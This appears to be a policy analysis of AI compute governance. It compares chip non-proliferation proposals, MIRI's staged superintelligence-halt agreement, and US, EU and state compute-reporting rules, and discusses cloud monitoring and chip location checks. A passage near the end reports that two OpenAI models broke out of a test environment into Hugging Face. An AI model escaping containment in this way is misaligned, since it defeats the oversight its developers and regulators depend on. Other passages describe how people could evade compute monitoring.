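The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, allows members to export nuclear material and processing equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards. Belfield would apply the same idea to chips. In one way, chips look easier to control than nuclear technology, because many steps in making an AI chip depend on a single company, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

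After that, the comparison with nuclear controls is harder to make. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Once a developer releases a trained model, anyone can copy it, and controls on chips cannot reverse the release.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that even one old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. If openly available models are good enough for most business and military purposes, many governments will not care much about access to the best chips.

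A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists objects that nuclear programmes divide sharply into civil and military, and AI does not. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* notes that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line between civil and military lay, and that governments had to negotiate it. This makes the objection less of a problem for Belfield, because governments could negotiate a line for chips too, although they would have to keep moving it as the technology improved.

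A more serious difference is that most countries never wanted nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* attributes there being only nine nuclear states mainly to the many governments that weighed the costs and decided against the bomb. Few governments have decided against advanced AI, so the Secure Chips Agreement would have to deny supplies to achieve much of what the nuclear regime achieved through voluntary restraint.

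The superpowers also shared an interest in the NPT. According to one study in Hatz's review, the treaty became possible only when each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop other countries from catching up. The Soviet Union had rejected an earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear technology, as an attempt to lock in US dominance. China could easily see a chip agreement among the United States and its allies the same way.

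### Objections and replies

Belfield concedes that withholding chips would encourage smuggling, but argues that existing controls already do and that most assessments found little diversion. Diversion is no longer small for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2025, though only about 3% of the world's.

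The agreement would also encourage countries to build their own chip industries. Belfield replies that self-sufficiency is years if not decades away, and this reply has held up better. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. But Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power within China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), so China would still have chips without American supply, though it would be far behind.

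Critics of the NPT complain that it divides the world into countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and countries that are not. Belfield expects the same complaint about the Secure Chips Agreement, perhaps from the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips but had no effective frontier AI regulation when Belfield wrote the paper. Belfield's only reply is a general one, that any critic must reckon with the existing chip controls and that bipartisan American support will keep them in place for the foreseeable future.

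That looked safer in 2024. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the US government withdrew a chip export rule it was reportedly considering and, in March 2026, launched a programme to promote exports of American AI. Nvidia was also preparing to sell its H200 chip to China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent US policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and warns that it unsettles the plans of the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. Belfield's agreement depends on these allies withholding chips, possibly at a cost to their own companies.

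The last objection is that the agreement would antagonise China further. Belfield replies that it would be less hostile than the current controls, because China could regain access to advanced chips by proving that it met the standard. But Belfield thinks the international agency will probably consist of US allies, without China. China could then regain access this way only if the allies admitted it later or let the agency certify a non-member.

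## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's staged agreement to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants everyone to stop trying to build superintelligence, so it would include China from the start, whereas Belfield expects an international AI agency to start without China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which could take decades. They presented the draft in 2026 at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

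### The limits

Members would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. Developers could use at most 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. No cluster outside a monitored facility could have more than 16 H100-equivalents, about what a well-funded university lab owns.

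Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission. The developer would first show its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute to the Coalition Technical Body, which employs the agreement's experts. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would then both have to approve the run in writing, so each government could veto the other's runs of this size. The developer could use only methods from an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the copies looked worrying. It could also make exceptions to the limits for work such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

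The United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, which would oversee the technical body and decide by consensus. Other countries could join the coalition and keep using AI chips under supervision. Coalition members would not sell chips to countries that stayed out.

### What 16 chips can do

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, they perform about 6.3×10^15 FLOP/s, so they need 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. Their figures are better for setting a limit because the draft agreement counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, and someone breaking the rules would presumably use the faster format.

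On either set of assumptions, the owner of an unmonitored cluster could soon exceed the amount of training compute that requires approval. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. The limit on further training of existing models is easier to break than the main limit. Sixteen chips could do 10^23 FLOP of further training on an openly released model in about six months, or in 73 days on Scher and colleagues' assumptions.

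More efficient methods make small clusters more worrying. Magic's run of 1.5×10^23 FLOP, which matched a leading Chinese model at predicting text, would take 16 H100s about nine months at 40% utilisation, if they had enough memory. The run would be illegal without approval, but inspectors could enforce this only if they knew about the run.

Someone could also link several small clusters. The draft treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, however far apart they are, so this would be illegal too. But 60 linked sites with 960 chips in total could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month if the slow connections between sites did not slow down training. In practice they would, and the draft would restrict research into reducing that slowdown.

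### Six stages

Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. In Appendix C, they describe a hypothetical scenario in which the United States and China might reach it in six stages. They do not specify a date, test result or incident that would move the countries to the next stage, and say only that the countries could do more as political will grows. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests what might create that will, such as an alarming near miss or a surge of public support for regulation.

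In stage one, the two leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. It includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Each country starts tracking its own AI chips and research, and publishes limited figures. Researchers begin work on verification.

In stage two, officials set up secure communication channels. Once a year, the governments confidentially describe their most consequential AI systems, including each system's capabilities, hardware and data centre locations. They also give notice of training runs above an agreed size. Other countries can volunteer some of the same information. Appendix C provides no formal checks at this stage, though each government could compare the other's statements with its own intelligence.

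Verification starts in stage three, when the two countries test ways of checking what chips are doing while they negotiate the training ban and the rules for chips and research. The full agreement takes effect in stage four. Inspectors then check where existing chips are, how their owners use them and where new ones go, and each government enforces the research restrictions at home.

Stage five is the long halt, during which researchers try to solve the safety problems and governments prepare for effects such as mass unemployment. The world goes ahead with superintelligence in stage six. Scher and colleagues don't say exactly when that should happen, but suggest waiting until researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want.

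The first two stages are a form of reporting, and either country could easily back out of them. Stage four is a much bigger step, because both would have to stop frontier training at about the same time and let the other's inspectors in. Three stages of preparation might build enough trust for that, but Appendix C does not explain what would persuade a government that was still unwilling by then.

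### Finding the chips

The draft gives countries 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it into a monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners, with monitoring added. Smaller owners might have to move their chips and use them remotely. The timeline in Appendix D, on finding chips, is less optimistic and allows two years for the smallest clusters.

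| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | When authorities would find it | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP (16-bit, 40% utilisation) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP (8-bit, 50% utilisation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 7 hours | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 3 days | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 29 days | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 10 months | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 5 years | 2 years |
| 1 | Never | 80 years | 32 years |

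Even under the faster assumptions, authorities would find most clusters before those clusters could finish a prohibited training run, though only shortly before. But a site with 100,000 chips could finish one in an afternoon. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to locate the large sites and train inspectors before the agreement starts.

The search begins with a legal duty to declare chips. Investigators then compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell. The resulting list resembles Belfield's registry, except that investigators would have to reconstruct it for chips that companies have already sold.

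Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, and a big data centre needs transmission lines that satellites can see. Inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, since a data centre's power use could be passed off as a smelter's.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. The chips at such a site draw only 7 megawatts. Epoch AI, which works from public sources, finds sites under 100 megawatts harder to spot. Intelligence services have better tools, but they would probably need sales records and informants as well as satellites.

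For smaller clusters, investigators would get most of their information from people. They could interview the technicians who install cooling systems, or pose as buyers on the black market. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China through that market. Governments could offer whistleblowers asylum. They could also buy chips, including broken ones that someone might otherwise repair, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips into monitored facilities. A firmware update could make chips report their location, but owners could refuse to install it.

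A rival that suspects a country of cheating could use many of the same methods. Scher and colleagues rate sales records, power monitoring and whistleblowers as more useful to the rival than to the country's own authorities, but interviews and sting operations as less useful. The rival can also request a challenge inspection, which requires the suspected country to open the site within 24 hours. However, the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. As long as the United States and China are the council's only members, either can block an inspection on its own territory.

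Refusing an inspection would look very suspicious. The draft allows members to respond to credible evidence of a superintelligence project with sanctions, then cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. Relying on those options would be dangerous between two nuclear powers. The consensus rule is probably the weakest part of the verification scheme, because it lets a country refuse the inspection that could settle the matter peacefully.

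### Inspectors before secure chips

MIRI would send in inspectors before members had put monitoring features on their chips, whereas Belfield would have inspectors check features already in place. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors need to know where a chip is to tell whether someone is misusing it, and that owners could probably bypass existing chips' security. Inspectors would therefore have continuous access to the chips from the start. They could also use tamper-proof cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic from outside the chip.

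Inspectors would mainly have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does. Inspectors could therefore require network cables that are fast enough for the chips to answer users' questions but too slow for them to train a large model together. They could also rerun some of the operator's declared jobs to check the declarations. If inspectors could not be confident about what the chips were doing, the operator would have to turn the chips off.

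Tamper-resistant features on the chips would come later, to allow more uses with fewer intrusive inspections. Scher and colleagues expect these features to take two to five years to develop, drawing on a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The features would have to withstand tampering by a capable state that feared the consequences of being caught. Once they were developed, building new chips with them might take about four more years, but Scher and colleagues hope existing chips could be retrofitted in one or two, provided that inspectors already know where the chips are. On these figures, data centres would need inspectors for roughly three to nine years.

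Hardware enforcement is optional in the draft. The technical body could require a way to switch chips off remotely if inspectors could not verify their use. The commentary also suggests chips that need regular approval from several countries, so that a country leaving the agreement could no longer use its chips.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. But these are American inspectors at American plants, and the United States would find it much harder to accept a Chinese inspector in a Pentagon data centre. The draft therefore allows more automated checks and less foreign access at sensitive sites. Governments would probably insist on these limits, but a military data centre is also where a government would most likely hide a secret project.

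The scheme also focuses on training because, as of August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models could do much to advance superintelligence by themselves. They warn that it is much harder to check what a finished model is working on. AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research, so inspectors would probably have to check inference from the start as well.

### Why the limits are so low

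Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that researchers can estimate how well a larger model will predict text, but cannot easily infer from that what the model will be able to do. The estimates also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake hard. It would prefer to limit abilities directly, but developers can measure those only after training the model.

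The limits also allow for delay, since MIRI expected the agreement to take effect one or two years after publication. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a 10^24 FLOP run would by then match a 2025 run of 3×10^24 to 9×10^24 FLOP. In December 2025, however, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the compute needed to catch up with existing models might fall 60-fold a year. After one year at that rate, a 10^24 FLOP run would match a 2025 model trained with 6×10^25 FLOP, and the limit would no longer look especially cautious.

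MIRI calls its choice of limits a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to create superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts, and that 10^22 FLOP is too little even with methods that someone develops secretly afterwards.

The draft restricts research as well as compute because better algorithms would let developers reach the same AI abilities with fewer chips. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, authorities would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years to hold AI abilities to the same level. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers. The research restrictions would cover more efficient training methods, training across distant sites and the design of faster AI chips. Governments would interview AI researchers and track where they work.

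### Costs and criticism

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They also accept that a government could abuse its power to monitor chips and researchers. They respond that a company that built a superintelligence it could control would give a few people far more power. They add that limits on what officials may monitor could reduce the risk of abuse, but the draft agreement leaves most of these limits to each country.

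The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also considered destroying all AI chips. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild its hardware, which would give other countries much longer to respond. The institute chose monitoring instead so that people could keep using existing AI models, and it is optimistic that inspectors would catch violations in time.

Critics disagree about whether the limits are too strict. One reader of MIRI's post pointed out that EU rules identify high-risk models at 10^25 FLOP and California's at 10^26, and warned that regulators might dismiss anything lower. The reader suspected that political feasibility had determined those thresholds. MIRI agreed and said it had concentrated on safety. Another reader thought superintelligence might be possible with only 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about a day, in which case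 no practical limit on chips would prevent it.

Another objection is that the halt would also slow safety research, because more capable models are useful as research assistants and as subjects for experiments. This argument favours Plan A, a rival proposal published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. thezvi writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the plan also involves a deal with China and monitoring of the world's main sources of compute, but would still lead to superintelligence by about 2040. Scher and colleagues reply that a model good enough to solve the hardest safety problems might itself be too dangerous to build. This is the main disagreement between the two plans, and better chip monitoring would not settle it.

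Critics have also asked why the United States would agree to slow down, and whether it should wait for China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox that the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers largely build on American progress, so slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, the United States could take the first steps before any joint declaration.

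### The US–China talks of 2026

The two governments have started to discuss AI, though on a much smaller scale than MIRI proposes. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during trade consultations in September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed later that month to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and to a channel for warnings about serious incidents involving either country's models. By mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

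Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, The Star reported in *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) that officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result. Afterwards, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account, China said that AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

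None of these reported results commits either country to declare its chips, give notice of large training runs or accept inspectors, though officials may have discussed verification in private. The incident channel resembles one part of MIRI's second stage, but none of the reported results has the countries share chip figures, as they would in the first stage. Any duty to report training compute therefore still comes from domestic or EU law.

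## Reporting rules in the United States and the European Union

For about fifteen months, until January 2025, the US federal government required companies to report training compute. The European Union now requires this. California and New York use compute to decide which developers their laws cover, but neither state lists a compute figure among the required disclosures.

### The US executive order of 2023

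Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the government about any training run above 10^26 FLOP. They also had to describe how they protected the model from theft and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP.

The order also covered hardware, as Heim and colleagues explain. Anyone who owned or was developing a cluster faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, with networking above 100 Gbit/s, had to report its existence and location. The networking condition excluded large collections of chips too poorly connected to train one model together. Cloud companies had to report foreign customers who trained a model above the 10^26 threshold.

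In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to make the developers' reports quarterly. Companies would have had to declare covered training runs and clusters, including any they planned for the next six months, and then answer the bureau's questions. The proposal raised the networking threshold to 300 Gbit/s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau finished the rule.

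Ansari takes the order as evidence that governments can administer compute reporting, although nobody tested whether the reports were accurate. The order may not show even that much, because Grok-3, the first known model above 10^26 FLOP, came out a month after the revocation. The order also covered planned runs, so the government may have received some reports about models of that size, but it had little time to use them.

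### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents.

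A developer can argue that its model is an exception to the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its test results or number of users. Most developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation that includes the training compute, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

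The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. The office has few people for this work. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began.

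### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law covers developers as soon as they start a run they intend to take past the threshold.

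A frontier developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, but the report only has to cover items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Frontier developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. None of these documents has to state the training compute, so a developer that believes it used less than 10^26 operations does not file.

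New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register by that date. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reported in November that the state had opened registration.

As introduced, the New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a company's registration to list its names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It also lets the new state office consider additional reporting requirements, so New York could perhaps ask for compute figures without passing another law. Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and repeat violations can carry penalties of up to $3 million.

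Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Federal proposals in 2026

According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the White House issued a new order on advanced AI in June 2026 that relies on voluntary checks before release. The order therefore does not restore the duty to report compute. In the same week, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan were circulating a draft Great American AI Act, and OpenAI published a blueprint that would write the state laws' common requirements into federal law and then override the state laws.

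Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint does not define the threshold at which a company would face its audits and evaluations. If Congress copied California's definition, the United States would again have a federal 10^26 threshold, but companies would still not have to report the figure unless Congress added that requirement. Khan worries more that Congress could override the state laws years before federal evaluators had the methods to replace them.

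*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own AI research.

### Which rules a 90-day run triggers

Suppose that a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days, at 40% of their peak speed:

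100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1×10^26 FLOP

Cloud companies bill by the hour, so the same calculation is also useful in chip-hours. The run takes 216 million chip-hours, each contributing about 1.4×10^18 FLOP. It passes 10^25 FLOP on the third day, after 7 million chip-hours, and 10^26 FLOP on the 29th day, after 69 million.

The table compares this run with one on 5,000 chips, which reaches about 1.6×10^25 FLOP in the same time.

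| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | 100,000 chips | 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, training runs | 10^26 FLOP | Revoked January 2025 | Above | Below |
| US order, clusters | 10^20 FLOP/s and 100 Gbit/s | Revoked January 2025 | Borderline | Below |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Above | Above |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 | Above | Below |
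| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Above | Below |

The cluster result is borderline because an H100's exact peak for dense 16-bit arithmetic is 989 trillion FLOP/s. A hundred thousand of them reach 9.9×10^19 FLOP/s, just short of the threshold. At 8 bits the same chips are twice as fast, which puts the cluster well over the threshold.

In the EU, the developer of the larger run would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would pass 10^25, which for a planned run of this size is probably before training starts. California would treat the company as a frontier developer from the first day but would require no report on the model until release. New York's law would apply if the company developed, deployed or operated the model at least partly in the state. The run would also easily meet ARI's spending test, since 216 million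 chip-hours cost more than $100 million at any price above 46 cents an hour.

Like the smaller run, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP. If California counts their compute the same way Anthropic does, it does not require the model reports for them, though Anthropic must still publish a safety framework if any of its models is above the threshold.

### What cloud companies could report

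A developer that rents its chips leaves records with its cloud company. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies use these records to check developers' reports. The companies would confirm who the customer is, estimate how much compute it used and work out what kind of job it ran.

The billing records are the most useful because they show which chips a customer rented and for how long, and they are hard for the customer to falsify. For the 90-day run, 216 million chip-hours would give at most 7.8×10^26 FLOP, assuming the chips ran at full speed. If the cloud company also measures how busy the chips were and finds 40%, the estimate falls to 3.1×10^26 FLOP, which an authority can compare with the developer's figure. The cloud company can make this estimate without seeing the customer's code or data.

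It could also warn the customer or the authority before a run reaches the threshold. Ansari describes a proposal to set alerts at fixed fractions of the threshold. At 40% utilisation, an alert at half of 10^26 operations would come after 35 million chip-hours.

A customer could try to stay below the alerts by moving a training run between cloud companies, training for 14 days on one cloud and then copying the unfinished model to the next. If the run were spread across seven companies, each would see at most 4.8×10^25 FLOP, just under the alert at 5×10^25. Heim and colleagues therefore want cloud companies to record the speed of the rented cluster as well as the total compute. Each of the seven would see a customer with 100,000 chips, which is suspicious enough to prompt a question. Heim and colleagues also want companies to report in a common format, so that an authority can add up the compute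 used across clouds.

The authority has to know when several cloud customers are really the same one. Cloud companies already hold names, payment details and the internet addresses customers log in from, but someone determined to hide can fake much of this. Banks investigate the real owners behind their riskiest customers, and Heim and colleagues suggest doing the same for the few cloud customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model. In early 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed identity checks for all foreign cloud customers, which critics called ineffective and bad for privacy. Checks on only a few dozen very large customers would be much easier to defend.

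### Telling what the chips are doing

A chip-hour total does not show what the customer used the chips for. Workload classification means estimating this from signs such as power use and network traffic. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks, with regular traffic between them and little to the outside world.

*An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) tested a classifier on records from 3,430 deep learning jobs on a research cluster at MIT. The classifier identified which kind of neural network each job was running from seven readings per chip, including temperature, memory use and power draw. Policy papers often cite its 95% accuracy, which Ansari describes as accuracy "in identifying AI training". However, the experiment did not test whether the classifier could distinguish AI from other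 computing, such as a climate simulation, or training a model from using it to answer questions.

The test conditions were also easy. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the researchers ran and labelled the jobs themselves, using 26 common network designs on a cluster with 448 V100s, a chip two generations older than the H100. Nobody was trying to disguise a job. Ansari notes that researchers have not systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion, and that accuracy falls when a customer splits training between cloud companies.

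The 95% would probably be lower in practice, for two reasons. Weiss and colleagues divided their data by chip rather than by job, so readings from the same job could end up in both the training set and the test set. Their best classifiers also relied on summaries of the whole job, which come too late to stop a run. In Tang and colleagues' tests, one of the better methods scored 93% with a minute of data from the middle of a job but 82% with the first minute, perhaps because most jobs start by loading data similarly.

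Even if the classifier really were 95% accurate, a cloud company running 1,000 large jobs, ten of them reportable, would get about 50 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones. Heim and colleagues accept that this may be too many false alarms. They suggest first asking the few customers with enough hardware for a frontier run what they are doing, then using the classifier to check their answers. That is more sensible than searching through everyone's jobs, and it may not need near-perfect accuracy.

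### Why nobody checks the figures

Ansari finds that the EU, the US order and Britain's voluntary arrangements all depended on developers' own compute figures. None had an independent technical way to confirm that a figure was accurate or that a developer had declared all its training runs.

The EU AI Office's new powers help only a little to verify how much compute a developer used for training. The office can demand documents, but the developer writes them. Testing a finished model measures its capabilities, not the number of operations used to train it. The office could presumably also ask for cloud invoices, which would provide a check on companies that rent their chips, but not on those that own them, such as Google. None of the EU, California or New York laws requires cloud companies to report separately, and none yet includes the signed totals that chips might one day produce.

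The difficulty became obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. A company can conceal a training run even more easily than an incident like this, because the run may not harm anyone who could report it.

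California's legislature seems to have recognized the problem. From January 2027, a state department must review the definition of a frontier model every year and consider whether it is "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer", but the department can only recommend changes.

While no one checks the reported figures, a low threshold is harder to evade because a developer has to understate its compute by more. The developer of the 90-day run could escape California's law by understating its compute by a factor of just over three, but would need a factor of 31 to escape the EU's presumption. It would then also have to explain how it had used 100,000 chips for the other 87 days.

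### Compute as a measure of capability

An accurate compute figure can still be a poor guide to what a model can do, most clearly in the case of distillation. The student model in the earlier example, at 5×10^24 FLOP, is below every threshold in the table, however large its teacher was. California's definition does not mention teacher models. The AI Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. This would include the compute used to generate the teacher's examples, but it is unclear whether it would include the compute used to train the teacher.

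Both laws count fine-tuning, but it adds so little compute that a model can become much more capable while its total barely changes, as with OpenAI's o1. California's wording could also cover too much. Its total includes the original training run, so the hospital in the earlier example, which adapted someone else's model, would arguably have trained a frontier model.

The thresholds do not count the compute a model uses to answer. A model with 1.4 trillion parameters needs about 2.8×10^12 FLOP for each token it produces. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 2.8×10^15 FLOP, and one that follows a million tokens of reasoning takes about a thousand times as much. The extra reasoning may make the answer far better without changing the model's training compute.

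As training budgets grow, a fixed compute threshold covers more models, while better algorithms let equally capable models fall below it. Ansari cites an estimate that the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months, so more models cross the threshold, including some that are no longer remarkable. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take only about 10^25 in two years, which would put the new model below a 10^26 threshold. These opposing trends help explain why experts' advice conflicts. Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26, while Anthropic now wants American law to use 10^25.

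Heim and Koessler give the usual reply, that compute only has to be a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test, and almost every company can tell immediately that it is far below the threshold. ARI accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy. It would have the regulator review the threshold regularly, then move to a definition based on capabilities once a workable one exists.

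This argument is a good defence of the EU's law, because the Commission can remove a harmless model from the list or add a dangerous one trained with compute below the threshold. It is a weaker defence of California's law, under which a model below 10^26 operations is never reconsidered. Including too many models wastes some time, but a model the filter misses is not caught later. That favours a low threshold with an easy exemption process, which is also where Aguirre would start.

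OpenAI has suggested measuring the model instead. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Their suggested measure, from Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, another way of expressing the prediction loss described earlier. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equivalent to an even choice among ten tokens.

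Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing the company's own perplexity figures and offering to work together on the idea. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which the measure does not capture. A regulator would also need access to the model to check its perplexity, whereas it can at least estimate compute from the chips and the electricity bill.

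## The Chip Security Act and checks on where chips are

None of these laws requires anyone to produce evidence from the chips themselves. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, could be the first to do so. Exporters would have to show that their advanced AI chips had not ended up in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Most supporters favour checking this with a timed signal that each chip answers, which shows roughly where the chip is. This is a simple kind of attestation that covers a chip's location but not what it computes.

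In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, described plans for two sets of rules. The first would check that chips were where their export licences allowed. The second would stop unlicensed chips from starting up. This would be a form of hardware enforcement and technically harder. The bills that Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced later that month kept the location checks and left stronger measures to a study.

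### What the bill requires, and when

Cotton's version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), has two stages. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Within a year, the Secretary would also assess what other security mechanisms the chips should have. The assessment would have to cover ways to verify a chip's workload and to change how a smuggled chip functions. These mechanisms come close to the later stages of Aguirre's plan. Any mechanism the Secretary judged appropriate would become compulsory within another two years.

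Huizenga offered a softer version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Within 180 days | Within one year, after a report to Congress (210 days) and draft rules (270 days) |
| What chips need | Location verification | Any mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has gone to a country of concern |
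| Reports of suspected diversion or tampering | Compulsory | At the Secretary's discretion |
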